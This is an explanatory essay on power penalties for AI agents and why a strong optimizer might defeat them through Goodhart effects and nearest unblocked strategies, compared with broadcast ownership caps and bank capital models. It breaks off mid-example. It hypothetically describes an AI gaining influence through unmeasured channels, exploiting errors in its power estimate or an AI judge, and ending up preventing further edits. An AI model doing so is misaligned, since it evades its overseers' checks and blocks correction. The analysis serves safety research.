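# Strong optimization and the gap between an AI system's measured and actual power

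## Power penalties and the argument that a strong optimizer defeats them

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, usually over many steps and with little supervision. One example is a program that runs an online shop, setting prices and ordering stock by itself. An agent's objective is the rule that scores each outcome, and optimization is the search for plans whose outcomes score highly. A strong optimizer searches a very large set of plans and reliably picks those that score best, while a weak one picks the best of a few familiar plans.

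Designers can seldom put everything they care about into an objective. If the shop agent is scored on monthly profit, the score leaves out whether its suppliers stay independent and whether it interferes in local politics. Some safety researchers have therefore proposed a power penalty, a term in the objective that lowers the agent's score as its measured power rises. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) lists the idea as a research direction. AI models would estimate which systems are gaining more power than they need, and could then apply a penalty to discourage it.

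### The penalized objective

In its simplest form the objective is

R − λM

where R is the task score, M is measured power (the number that the penalty computes) and λ, the Greek letter lambda, is the weight of the penalty. With λ at zero the agent ignores its measured power altogether. With λ at 2 it will give up as much as two points of task score to bring M down by one.

Power penalties take their form from a wider family of proposals that penalize an agent's impact on its surroundings. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the general version as the designer's reward minus λ times the distance between the state the agent brings about and a baseline, such as the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing. The paper also describes why λ is hard to set. Where ordinary actions have large and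 chaotic effects, the agent stops acting unless λ is small, but a small λ may let harmful side effects through.

Actual power is the agent's ability to bring about outcomes, including through others, whether or not the penalty counts it. An agent gains or uses power through channels such as money, computing resources, persuasion or a helper, and a channel is open if the penalty does not measure it. The gap between actual and measured power is the power that comes through open channels, plus any error in measuring the rest. Some invented figures for the shop agent show how the gap enters the calculation.

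| Plan | R | M | Actual power | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the rival shop | 10 | 6 | 6 | 10 | 4 | −20 |
| Run its own shop well | 7 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Talk the rival's owner into following its advice | 9 | 1 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 4 |

Without a penalty, the agent buys the rival. With a penalty, an agent that never thinks of persuasion goes back to running its own shop, as the designer wanted, but one that does think of it ends up with as much actual power as buying the rival would have given it. Raising λ doesn't change this, because persuasion and honest shopkeeping have the same measured power, so persuasion scores two points higher at every value of λ.

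The problem appeared in one of the earliest proposals of this kind. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) suggested that designers might want a cleaning robot to avoid positions from which it could easily do harm, such as being in a room full of electronics with a bucket of water. It considered penalizing empowerment, a measure of how much information an agent's possible actions can carry into the future state of its environment. It also explained why this penalty would not work as written. An agent with a button that cuts the electricity to a million houses gets only one bit of empowerment from it, because its only options are to press or not press. An agent whose every move someone writes down in a notebook has maximum empowerment but may have hardly any effect on anything else. The penalty could even reward breaking a vase now, since that removes the option of breaking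 it later. Alexander Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), adds that empowerment can jump when the designer changes the time horizon, which is an arbitrary choice.

### Why power helps with most goals

A power penalty has work to do only if power would otherwise raise the agent's score. The usual reason for thinking so is that money, information and continued existence are useful for almost anything an agent might be after. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this into mathematics. They define the power of a state, roughly, as the best score an agent could achieve from there on, averaged over many possible reward functions (rules that assign a reward to each state). In symbols,

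POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the state, R(s) is the reward for being in it, V* is the best attainable total reward starting from it, E is the average over reward functions, and γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for starting in s, which the agent did not control. The factor in front keeps the number finite as γ approaches 1.

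Suppose an agent must choose between two branches, and the right branch contains a copy of everything on the left plus further options. For any reward function that favors going left, swapping the rewards between matching states produces one that favors going right. Going right is therefore optimal for at least half of the rearrangements of any reward function. Shutdown is the extreme case of a branch with few options. The theorems cover perfectly optimal behavior in finite environments, which real systems only approximate.

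Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reaches a similar result with decision trees and randomly drawn goals. He finds some truth in the claim but thinks it is less useful for prediction than its defenders hope, because we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing its final goals. The claim is more useful for predicting agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, denies that such results show AI systems will seek power on a catastrophic scale. The case against power penalties requires only the much weaker claim that power helps with R, which is plainly true when R is profit.

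### The argument from Goodhart's law

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for the thing a designer cares about, and Goodhart's law is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking its target once someone optimizes it. The name comes from the economist Charles Goodhart. Applied to a power penalty, the argument runs:

1. Measured power M is a proxy for actual power. Over the plans the designers had in mind, the two rise and fall together, though not exactly.
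2. Actual power helps the agent raise its task score R.
3. The agent compares a very large number of plans and picks the one with the highest R − λM.
4. Plans that score highest tend to combine a lot of useful power with a low reading of it, so they are disproportionately plans where M errs on the low side.
5. Therefore the agent tends to hold more actual power than M shows, and the shortfall grows as the agent searches more plans.

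The argument doesn't require an agent that wants to deceive anyone. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article about a term that Eliezer Yudkowsky coined, explains the fourth step through a known effect in decision analysis, the optimizer's curse. Suppose five actions are each worth $10, with estimates that are typically off by $2, and five others each lose $20, with estimates that are typically off by $100. Someone who picks the action with the highest estimate will probably pick a losing one (about nine times in ten, if the errors follow a bell curve), because a large overestimate can easily make a losing action look better than the good ones. Since M enters the objective with a minus sign, the errors that lead a penalized agent to choose an action are the ones that make its power look small.

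The fifth step is the weakest. *Goodhart's Curse* concedes that nobody has yet written out the exact conditions convincingly, and it gives a counterexample in which proxy and target follow a joint bell curve with a positive correlation. In that case, picking the highest proxy value is still the best way to get a high target value. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on the tails of the error, meaning how often very large errors occur. Over-optimizing the proxy can be useless for the true goal or actively harmful to it, and harm is more likely when the tails are long.

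In an example from the philosopher Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, whether optimizing a proxy does harm depends on the starting point. Two goods, x and y, matter equally, so true value is x + y. Neither can fall below zero, and limited resources keep 2^x + 2^y from exceeding 20. An optimizer that maximizes only x pushes it to about 4.25 and drives y to zero. This is a loss from (3, 3), where true value is 6, but a small gain from (2, 2), where it is 4, because the floor under y limits how much can be lost. The counterpart of that floor for a power penalty is a limit on how much power an agent can gain through the open channels. If every open channel is narrow, even a perfect search gains little from them. The Goodhart argument therefore needs at least one open channel that is wide, and whether there is one depends on the measure and on the agent's environment.

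### Four ways for a power measure to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that make proxies fail. All four could affect a measure of power, and they need different fixes.

In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the target plus a random error, so selecting on the proxy also selects on the error. Height correlates with skill at basketball, but the tallest candidate is unlikely to be the best player. A power measure that estimated a contract's influence from its dollar value would be too high for some contracts and too low for others, and a penalized agent would tend to choose the underestimated ones. Any inexact measure has this problem. Scott Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, nevertheless calls it by far the most benign variant, because following the proxy remains the best available choice.

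In extremal Goodhart, optimization pushes the system into conditions where the relationship between proxy and target no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds the instrument's tolerance. If designers calibrate M on weak agents, for whom influence costs money, it could likewise read too low for an agent that writes free software on which half the world's hospitals come to depend. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that this failure is harder to anticipate than noise, because behavior changes sharply as the system scales up. The breadth of the search also matters a lot. In a model from Garrabrant's post, someone draws random points from a correlated bell curve with a hard outer boundary and keeps the one with the highest proxy value. At first, more draws improve both proxy and target, but after enough draws the chosen point lies at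 the boundary and the correlation no longer matters.

Causal Goodhart happens when someone changes the proxy without affecting the target. A person who took up basketball to grow taller would be making this mistake. The designers of a power penalty might make it too, if they noticed that influential systems use a lot of computing and decided to penalize computing. If a system is influential because many people rely on it, and that reliance causes the heavy computing, the agent can use less computing and keep its influence.

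The adversarial variant involves another party with goals of its own. It includes what Manheim and Garrabrant call the cobra effect, after a story, possibly untrue, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. In their formula, the agent's new goal is its old goal plus the regulator's metric. R − λM has that form, with R as the old goal and −λM as the incentive. They write that the effect arises when the agent changes some cause of the metric that the regulator never observed or that had always stayed constant. For a power measure, that cause might be the habit of holding assets in one's own name, which every earlier agent had followed and which M's accuracy depends on. Garrabrant suggests that keeping a metric secret can work against weaker adversaries, as when a firm doesn't tell employees how it evaluates them. That defense is hardly available here, since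 an agent that plans with R − λM has to calculate M for every plan it considers.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the classification's "adversarial" category is too broad to be very useful and that plain noise isn't what Goodhart's original law was about. Noise does seem to be the smallest problem for power penalties, because an open channel is a systematic omission that averaging over more measurements won't fix.

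### The nearest unblocked strategy

Goodhart's law concerns the errors of a measure across all plans. A related argument starts from a single plan that the designers have already noticed and prohibited. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on a wiki about AI alignment, gives the name to the plan most like a forbidden one that the prohibition does not cover. For a power penalty the premises are:

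1. An agent favors a plan X because X leads to a high task score.
2. The designers add a penalty that covers X.
3. Some similar plan X′ leads to nearly the same score by nearly the same means, and the penalty does not cover it.
4. The agent finds X′ and, with X now too costly, X′ scores best.
5. Therefore the agent adopts X′, which may be about as harmful as X.

Arbital illustrates this with an AI whose goal is to make people happy. As it becomes more capable, it considers giving them heroin, and the programmers attach a penalty of 100 points to that. It then considers cocaine and, after the programmers prohibit a longer list of drugs, inventing one that isn't on the list. When they forbid it to administer any psychoactive drug by force, it plans to build a separate machine that will. It then considers paying people to take the drug, and later an advertising campaign. After each patch the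 AI looks well behaved until its range of options widens again, and by the end it is capable enough to prevent further edits. Building a machine, paying people and persuading them are all ways to exercise power, and a measure that counted only the agent's own actions would miss all three.

The article lists three preconditions. First, the AI chooses actions for their consequences, or runs some other search that can land on X′ for the reason it landed on X. Second, the domain is rich, meaning that X has too many relevant neighbors for the designers to be sure they have described them all. *Rich domain* adds that the known rules don't make it easy to place firm limits on what is achievable. Third, the designers cannot identify exactly what they value in the domain. A chess program has an exact definition of winning, so nobody has to keep patching its criteria for a good position. An exact formula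 for actual power would likewise remove the need to keep patching a power penalty, since M would then have no gap to exploit.

Logical tic-tac-toe is not a rich domain. If an agent playing it has a preference against the center square, its designers can check all nine squares and confirm that there is no X′, meaning no other square that serves the same purpose but falls outside the definition of "center". They lose that guarantee when the game is played in a real room with an opponent. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists ways to win a real game of chess that include bribing the referees and switching pieces while the opponent looks away. The argument is therefore weak for an agent confined to a small simulated world with a complete list of moves, and much stronger for one with an internet connection.

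One reply is that a capable system should understand the purpose of a prohibition. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* describes a cleaning robot that breaks a white vase, receives a rule against breaking white vases, and then breaks a blue one. The post proposes that the robot treat each rule as an example and infer the general restriction behind it. Readers of the post pointed out that modern learning methods tend to favor simple generalizations, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colors. But the simplest generalization is not always the intended one. "Avoid whatever raises M" is simpler than "avoid gaining power", and both fit every training example equally well.

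Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, raised a different objection in a comment below the Arbital article. He agreed that maximizing something while ruling out bad solutions with an ad hoc penalty looks doomed, so he doubted that anyone would build such a system. If he is right, the argument is sound but applies to few real systems. It would still apply to power penalties, which have that form unless M is much better than ad hoc.

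### How a human evader differs from an optimizer

People often find gaps in rules. *Goodhart's Curse* gives the example of accountants who rework a bank's balance sheet until it meets the legal definition of capital reserves. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite Volkswagen, which programmed its engines to cut emissions only when monitored. The Arbital article treats such behavior as evidence for its thesis, but cautions that "humans obeying the law make poor analogies for mathematical algorithms". Proponents rely on that difference, arguing that a strong optimizer should find open channels that human evaders miss, or use ones that humans don't consider worth using. At least five differences could matter, and each is a conjecture that the history of real caps can support or undermine.

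The obvious difference is breadth of search. A tax lawyer considers perhaps a few dozen structures, most of them used before, while a strong optimizer considers vastly more, including plans a person would find absurd. The gap is smaller than it looks, though, because a whole industry of advisers works on a legal cap over many years, and firms soon copy each other's discoveries. If firms made a cap ineffective within a few years, then modest search was enough, and the optimizer's extra breadth adds little to the explanation of why such limits fail.

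A firm also has to pay its lawyers whether or not a scheme works, so it goes ahead only if the gain exceeds their fees plus the expected sanction. A penalized agent goes ahead whenever the gain in R exceeds λ times the rise in M. If it acts through an open channel, M doesn't rise, so any gain in R is enough. Anything that lowers R, such as money spent on the scheme, still restrains the agent, but the agent needs less effort than a firm to think up the scheme and compare it with a million others.

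Fear of sanctions restrains people even when the wording of a rule favors them, because they can't be sure how a judge will read it and because disgrace can be worse than the fine. Many people also have scruples. Thorstad remarks that he has plenty of uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and the welfare of others. The bare objective R − λM includes neither fear of sanctions nor scruples unless the designers put them into R or M. An AI system that acquired something like scruples in training would behave more like Thorstad than like an optimizer of the bare objective.

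People who evade rules usually need accomplices to lend a name, sign the accounts or keep quiet, and any accomplice may refuse, demand a share or go to the authorities. An agent that can write software or run copies of itself may not need accomplices. This advantage depends on how the agent gains influence, since an agent that works by persuading people has to deal with people who could expose it.

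Finally, a court or regulator can enforce the purpose of a rule. If an arrangement satisfies every word of a cap but defeats its purpose, a judge may treat it as a breach, and a regulator may rewrite the rule. M is a fixed calculation that applies only as written. Designers can revise it after they notice a problem, as the programmers do in the heroin story, but only while they can still see what the agent is doing and it still lets them make changes. They could also build judgment into the measure by having another AI model assess the agent's power, as Hendrycks and Mazeika propose. But Hendrycks and Mazeika also warn that an optimizer will exploit errors in learned models of human values. An AI judge of power would be open to the same attack, because the agent benefits whenever the judge underestimates its power.

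## How firms get around caps: broadcast ownership and bank capital

Since 1941 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the agency that licenses American broadcasters, has limited how much of the country's television one owner may hold. The limit closely resembles a power penalty on an AI system, because it aims to restrain influence over what people watch by capping a number that stands in for that influence. Broadcasters have had decades to find ways around the limit, and much of what they did is on the public record because they need the FCC's approval to transfer a license.

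### What the broadcast cap counts

At first the FCC limited only the number of stations an owner could have. The limit was three in 1941, five from 1944, seven from 1954 and twelve from 1984, according to the history in the FCC's *Amendment of Section 73.3555(e) of the Commission's Rules* (2026), a July 2026 draft of the order repealing the cap. A station in New York counted the same as one in rural Montana. So in 1985, to keep owners from getting much bigger by expanding only in the most populous markets, the FCC added a rule that no owner's stations could reach more than 25% of the nation's television households. In 1996 Congress told the FCC to raise that figure to 35% and drop the limit on the number of stations. The FCC raised the figure to 45% in 2003, and Congress lowered it to 39% the following year.

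The calculation is roughly

reach = (w₁H₁ + w₂H₂ + …) / H

Here H₁, H₂ and so on are the numbers of television households in each market where the owner has a station, and H is the national total. The weight w is 1 if the owner has a VHF station in the market (channels 2 to 13) and ½ if it has only UHF stations (channel 14 and above). The FCC introduced this "UHF discount" in 1985 because analog UHF signals reached fewer people. The discount remained after that reason disappeared in June 2009, when full-power stations finished switching to digital broadcasting, for which UHF channels are at least as good. An owner with only UHF stations can therefore reach 78% of households while its measured reach is 39%.

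The formula also errs in the other direction, by crediting an owner with every household in a market, including those that never watch the station. The National Association of Broadcasters, the industry's trade group, told the FCC that fewer than 10% of Americans were watching broadcast stations in any given minute of prime time in 2024. The cap exists to limit influence, but reach counts only the people an owner could address.

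The FCC (2016) abolished the UHF discount with effect from November 23, 2016, but exempted station groups that already existed, or had applications pending, on September 26, 2013. Broadcasters with UHF interests asked for reconsideration, and in April 2017 the agency restored the discount in *National Television Multiple Ownership Rule* (2017). It reasoned that the discount and the cap were linked, so it could not remove one without asking whether the other still made sense. Opponents sued, but a federal appeals court dismissed the case in 2018 because they lacked standing. The discount thus outlived its technical justification by 17 years, apart from some months in 2016 and 2017, even though everyone knew about the flaw and a short amendment would have fixed it.

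### Companies that hold the licenses

The cap applies to stations in which an owner has a "cognizable interest". A broadcaster at the cap can therefore try to run another station without having such an interest in it. The usual method is a "sidecar", a separately owned company that holds the license while the larger broadcaster operates the station under contract.

Sinclair Broadcast Group was an early user of this arrangement. It worked with Glencairn, later renamed Cunningham Broadcasting, mainly to get around a separate limit on owning several stations in one city. In 2001 the FCC concluded that Sinclair had been controlling Glencairn and fined the two companies $40,000 each, but it still granted the license transfers they wanted, on condition that they changed their agreements. Sinclair turned to Cunningham again in 2018, this time because of the national cap. It wanted to buy Tribune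 Media and proposed to reduce its reach by selling stations, including ones in Dallas and Houston that would go to Cunningham. The FCC asked whether Sinclair would remain the real owner and sent the matter to a hearing, and the merger collapsed. In 2020 Sinclair paid $48 million to settle investigations that covered, among other things, what it had disclosed about those sales.

The best record of how a sidecar works comes from Nexstar, the country's largest owner of television stations, and its partner Mission Broadcasting, a private company with two shareholders. In 2023 Mission applied to buy WADL, a station in Detroit, for $75 million. The FCC's *Consent to Assign the License of WADL(TV), Mount Clemens, Michigan* (2024) sets out the contracts that were to follow:

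- Nexstar would guarantee the bank loans that Mission might use for the purchase.
- Nexstar would sell all of the station's advertising, set the rates and keep 30% of the revenue.
- For $155,500 a month and an undefined "performance bonus", Nexstar would do the accounts, maintain the transmission equipment and negotiate the fees that cable and satellite companies pay to carry the station.
- Nexstar would have an option to buy the station later, at a price set by a formula based on its cash flow and Mission's debts.

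Mission already held licenses for 29 full-power stations in 26 markets, and Nexstar was involved in operating all of them. Nexstar also had an option to buy all of Mission's stock for as little as $100,000.

Nexstar disclosed all this to its investors. Accounting rules class Mission as a "variable interest entity" of Nexstar, meaning that Mission depends so heavily on its contracts with Nexstar that Nexstar has to include it in its own accounts. Nexstar said in its annual report that it receives "substantially all" of the available cash of such companies after they have paid their costs and debts. When opponents of the Detroit purchase pointed to this, Mission replied that securities law's definition of control did not bind the FCC. Nexstar was therefore already applying a measure that captured Mission's dependence on it every year, but the broadcast cap used a different one.

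In early 2024 Nexstar's reach under the FCC's formula was 39.2%, and the rules forgive an excess over the cap that comes from population growth. On its website, the company put its reach at more than 68% of households, counting partner stations. The sidecars explain rather little of the gap. Nexstar had its own station in 25 of Mission's 26 markets, so those households were already in its total. The exception was WPIX in New York, a market with about 6% of the country's television households. Most of the remaining gap of over 20 points must come from the UHF discount, which the FCC itself had written into the formula and which took no ingenuity to use.

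### Attribution rules and the test of de facto control

One of the FCC's two ways of dealing with sidecars is a set of attribution rules, which list the shareholdings, corporate positions and contracts that count as an interest in a station. The rules are a fuller measure than ownership alone, and the FCC has extended them as new arrangements appeared. In 1999 it added the "equity/debt plus" rule, partly because broadcasters were combining arrangements that the rules allowed individually. This rule attributes a station to a company that supplies more than 15% of the station's weekly programming and also holds loans and shares worth more than 33% of the license holder's assets. But firms can also see from such thresholds how far they can go without triggering the rules. Under the draft contracts for WADL, Nexstar would at first have supplied no programming, and the rule applies only when both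 conditions are met.

The other is a judgment about who is really in charge, which the FCC calls de facto control. Officials look at all the circumstances, especially who decides on programming, staff and finances. In March 2024 they applied this test to WPIX. Mission held the license, but Nexstar programmed and ran the station and took 100% of its revenue. The FCC found that Mission had apparently given up control, and that Nexstar had therefore breached the national cap. It also found that Nexstar had breached the cap on separate grounds, namely its programming of the station and its backing for Mission's debt.

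The FCC proposed penalties totaling $1,837,185, according to the law firm Lerman Senter's *FCC Issues $1.8 Million Penalty Against Nexstar and Mission; Orders Station Divestiture* (2024). Nexstar and Mission were each to pay $612,395 for transferring control without permission, and Nexstar another $612,395 for exceeding the national cap. The fine for exceeding the cap was the maximum the law allowed, and Communications Daily (2024) reported that the FCC had never before proposed a fine for that violation. The FCC also wanted Mission to sell WPIX to an independent buyer, or Nexstar to buy it and sell enough other stations to get back under the cap.

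Nexstar called the notice unlawful and asked the FCC to withdraw it, according to TV Tech's *Nexstar Disputes FCC $1.2M Fine, Order to Sell WPIX*. Mission Broadcasting (2024) pointed out that the full FCC had voted to give it the license in December 2020, and accused the agency of "revisionist history". Brendan Carr, then a commissioner in the minority, partly sympathized. According to Next TV's *FCC Orders Mission To Sell WPIX New York, Fines Nexstar $1.2 Million*, he worried that the agency was treating some features of the relationship as evidence of control after previously approving them. This complaint is reasonable, because when a regulator relies on judgment, a firm can't be sure in advance what the rule forbids.

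The same uncertainty lets the test cover deals that break no specific rule. A month after the WPIX notice, the FCC's Media Bureau ruled on the Detroit application. It found that the deal did not, on its face, violate any individual rule, and that many of the contracts resembled ones it had approved elsewhere. But it still attached several conditions, because such contracts "can become problematic in combination" and because of what had happened in New York.

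Judgment was slow, though. More than three years passed between the vote on the WPIX license and the notice about it, and Mission had already been in business for nearly 28 years, by its own account.

### The cap in late 2026

The cap is now close to its end because of the FCC's own decision rather than evasion. On March 19, 2026, the agency waived it so that Nexstar could buy TEGNA, another large station owner, for $6.2 billion. According to an FCC press release, the applicants said the combined company would have 265 full-power stations in 132 of the country's 210 markets. Developments Today's *A $6.2 Billion Deal and a Broken Ceiling* reported that it would reach 80% of television households, or 54.5% with the UHF discount. In its approval, the FCC (2026) instead emphasized that Nexstar would own less than 15% of television stations. Whether the company seems too big to a regulator depends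 largely on which of these three percentages the regulator looks at.

In July, an appeals court in Washington declined to block the FCC's approval of the Nexstar-Tegna merger, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Says It Won't Block FCC OK Of Nexstar-Tegna Deal*. But by August a federal judge had halted the merger, as Washington Examiner's *FCC removes TV broadcasters' market share cap* noted.

On August 6 the FCC, by then chaired by Carr, voted 2–1 to repeal the cap. The final rule, which the FCC (2026) published on November 12, takes effect on January 11, 2027, so the 39% limit is still formally in force in early December 2026. After that the agency will decide case by case whether a large merger serves the public interest. In its July draft, the FCC argued for repeal by saying it would not be "a radical departure from the current ceiling", since the UHF discount, an error in how reach was measured,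 already let an owner reach 78% of households.

The FCC's authority to repeal the cap is unsettled. Commissioner Anna M. Gomez argued in her dissent that Congress set the cap and only Congress can change it (Gomez, 2026, *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*). The majority argued that Congress merely told the agency to amend its own rule, and that the agency can amend that rule again. A coalition of unions and nonprofit groups has asked a federal appeals court in San Francisco to suspend the repeal while it hears their challenge (Butts, 2026, *Coalition Asks Appeals Court to Block FCC's Repeal of TV Ownership Rule*). Two associations representing pay-TV companies have brought similar cases in Washington (Jacobson, 2026, *As Expected, FCC Sued Over National TV Owner Cap Deletion*).

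The cap, though flawed, did restrain Nexstar while it lasted. In 2024 the company could not buy a station in a new market without selling others or getting a waiver. The FCC described WADL as only the second case of Nexstar running, or trying to run, a Mission station in a market where it owned no stations. Nexstar needed the FCC to set the limit aside before it could expand its reach from 68% of households to 80%.

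### From crude risk weights to banks' own models

Bank capital rules limit risk, not power, but they are a useful comparison because regulators replaced a crude measure of risk with a much more detailed one. Economists could then check the new measure against actual outcomes.

A bank's capital is, roughly, the part of its funding that comes from shareholders and not from depositors or lenders. It absorbs losses, so regulators require more of it when a bank's loans are riskier. The basic requirement is

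capital ≥ 8% × (sum of each loan × its risk weight)

A committee of central banks and supervisors in Basel concluded the first international agreement on these weights in 1988. It set only a handful, including 0% for loans to the governments of rich countries, 50% for home mortgages and 100% for loans to companies. A bank needed €80,000 of capital for a €1 million loan to any company, strong or weak. This gave banks a reason to prefer the riskier borrowers within each class, since those paid more interest and required no more capital.

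The Basel Committee's second agreement, from 2004, tried to fix this by letting banks use their own models, once their supervisors had approved them. For each borrower the bank estimates a probability of default, or PD, which is the chance that the borrower will fail to pay within a year. A formula then turns the PD into a capital requirement. Leaving aside an adjustment for the length of the loan, the requirement per euro lent is

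K = LGD × [N((G(PD) + √ρ × G(0.999)) / √(1 − ρ)) − PD]

LGD is the share of the loan that the bank would lose in a default, and ρ describes how strongly borrowers' fortunes move together. N is the cumulative distribution function of the bell curve, and G is its inverse. The first term inside the brackets is the share of such borrowers that would default in a year so bad that it comes once in a thousand years. Subtracting PD removes the defaults that the bank should expect and cover from its interest income.

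For a €1 million corporate loan that runs for two and a half years, with an LGD of 45%, the formula gives the following results.

| Reported PD | Risk weight | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 70% | €55,700 |
| 1.0% | 92% | €73,900 |
| 1.5% | 106% | €84,500 |
| 2.0% | 115% | €91,900 |

In principle this is much better than a flat €80,000. Its weakness is that the bank fills in the first column. If the true PD is 2% and the bank reports 1%, its capital requirement falls by about a fifth.

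### What German loans revealed

Germany introduced the model-based approach in 2007, and banks moved their loans to it in stages, so for some years loans under the old and new rules existed side by side. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2015) uses this overlap and detailed records of individual loans to compare the risk that banks reported with the defaults that followed.

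The banks' estimates were too low by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Loans made under the new approach defaulted more often and lost more money than loans made under the old one, yet the richer measure assigned them significantly lower risk weights.

Three further findings make it hard to explain the low estimates as honest mistakes, even though a financial crisis began soon after the reform. *Risk weights, lending, and financial stability*, an earlier paper from the same project, found no such error in the PDs for loans that had stayed under the traditional approach, where a low estimate saved the bank no capital. An unexpected crisis should have made both sets of estimates less accurate. Banks also charged higher interest on the loans they had made under the new approach, which suggests that they knew these were riskier. And in the version published in the *Journal of Finance*, Behn, Haselmann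 and Vig (2022) found that underreporting was more pronounced at banks that had more to gain from it, a pattern that random error would not be expected to produce. The evidence is still indirect, since banks did not adopt the models at random and nobody observed their intentions.

In the terms of Goodhart's law, this failure is systematic rather than noisy. The old risk weights were crude but hard to manipulate, since a bank can't easily classify a loan to a construction firm as a loan to a government. The new ones used far more information, but most of it came from the banks they were supposed to restrain. A power penalty that relied on the agent's own estimates of what it could achieve would have the same weakness.

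The richer measure did some of what its designers intended. Lending by banks that adopted the models became more sensitive to estimated risk, as *Risk weights, lending, and financial stability* also reports. As a side effect, large banks, which could use the models, gained at the expense of smaller banks. In a research brief on the study, Behn and colleagues concluded that making the rules still more complex was unlikely to help, and that simpler and more transparent rules would do better. Their results support the first conclusion more firmly than the second. They show that the models understated risk, but they don't show that banks would have been any safer under the 1988 weights, which also gave them a reason to lend to weak borrowers.

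### The output floor

Regulators ended up combining the two approaches. In December 2017 the Basel Committee agreed on an "output floor", under which a bank works out its total risk-weighted assets twice, once with its models and once with standardized weights that regulators set. The figure that counts is

the larger of (model total) and (72.5% × standardized total)

Suppose the standardized total is €100 billion and a bank's models give €65 billion. The bank has to use €72.5 billion, and it gains nothing by lowering its estimates until the models give €50 billion. A bank that would honestly report €90 billion can still lower its estimates to reach €72.5 billion. The floor therefore leaves some room for underreporting but limits the profit from it. The floor under y plays the same role in Neth's example of the two goods.

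Once the floor applies to a bank, small changes in the model's estimates no longer affect the requirement, and the standardized weights determine how much capital an extra loan requires. Those weights still group together companies of very different financial strength, so banks again have an incentive to lend to the riskier ones.

A designer could build a power penalty in the same way, by penalizing the agent according to whichever is larger, a detailed estimate of its power or some fraction of a crude count. This would limit what the agent could gain by exploiting errors in the detailed estimate, if the crude count was hard to manipulate. It would not limit power gained through a channel that neither measure covers. The bank rule works as well as it does because every loan appears in both calculations, so a bank would have to hide the loan itself to escape both.

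The floor has taken a long time to come into force because the Basel Committee's agreements have no legal effect until each jurisdiction writes them into its own rules. In the European Union, the floor started at 50% in January 2025, is 55% in 2026 and should reach 72.5% in 2030, with some temporary relief until the end of 2032. By then, more than two decades will have passed since the models were introduced. Britain's version is scheduled to begin in January 2027. Large American banks have faced a stricter rule for years. A 2010 law led regulators to make them meet the standardized requirement in full, so a low estimate from a model cannot take them below it.

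### What evasion cost, and where it stopped

Neither the broadcasters nor the banks had to search very hard for a way around their caps. Mission described its contracts as standard in the industry, and a bank that wants to hold less capital has an obvious number to adjust first. This is some evidence against the idea that caps fail because someone has searched through an enormous number of plans.

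Nexstar made strikingly little use of its plan. If a separate license holder keeps a market's households out of the count, a broadcaster with enough such partners could operate in every market in the country and still have a measured reach of 39.2%. Nexstar used such a partner in New York and tried to do so in Detroit. A penalized agent would have had no reason to stop there, as long as each further market raised its task score.

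The fine can hardly explain the restraint. Nexstar's share, $1,224,790, equaled a little over two hours of revenue for a company that took in about $5 billion a year. Having to give up a station in the country's largest market was a more serious threat, as was uncertainty about what the FCC would object to next. The agency stressed that its decision on WPIX applied only to the facts of that case. Even so, Charles Naftalin, a lawyer at Holland & Knight, told Communications Daily that any broadcaster with a sidecar would be "saying 'uh oh'".

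Nexstar also had to operate in public, and other companies stood to lose from its deals. The objections to the Detroit purchase came from associations of pay-TV companies, which expected to pay higher fees for the station if Nexstar negotiated them. The associations could quote the draft contracts and Nexstar's annual report because the law required Nexstar and Mission to file them. A penalized agent faces no such opposition unless its designers make it disclose its dealings and give someone a reason to read the disclosures.

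The banks come closer to the optimizer of the Goodhart argument. They needed no outside partner. Developing a model and getting it approved was expensive, but after that, reporting a slightly lower PD cost almost nothing, and the banks with the most to gain understated it the most. Even those banks understated it by a percentage point or less, although they would have gained more under the formula from far larger understatements. They probably held back because supervisors review the models and can compare a bank's forecasts with its later defaults. That check works because defaults eventually become visible, whereas power that an agent gains through an open channel may leave no comparable record until the agent uses it.

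## A model of a penalty that counts only some forms of power

Broadcasters and banks exploited gaps in particular rules. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) study the general question of what an optimizer does to anything its objective leaves out. Their model is not about power, but it becomes a model of an incomplete power penalty if some of the things left out are forms of human control.

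### Attributes, resources and floors

In the model, a state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute that people value. People's utility U rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a cost function that also rises with every attribute. Each attribute k has a minimum value, bₖ. The designers give the robot a proxy objective that depends on only J of the L attributes and rises with each of those. The robot then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as resources allow.

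Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content online. People care about four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, which represents users' limited attention and limited screen space. Utility is highest, at 20, when each attribute is at 5. But well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers' proxy includes only revenue and engagement. If no attribute can fall below zero, fully optimizing the proxy raises those two to about 7.1 each and lowers the other two to zero, for a total utility of about 14.1.

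The damage comes late. With invented starting values, the system might go through these stages:

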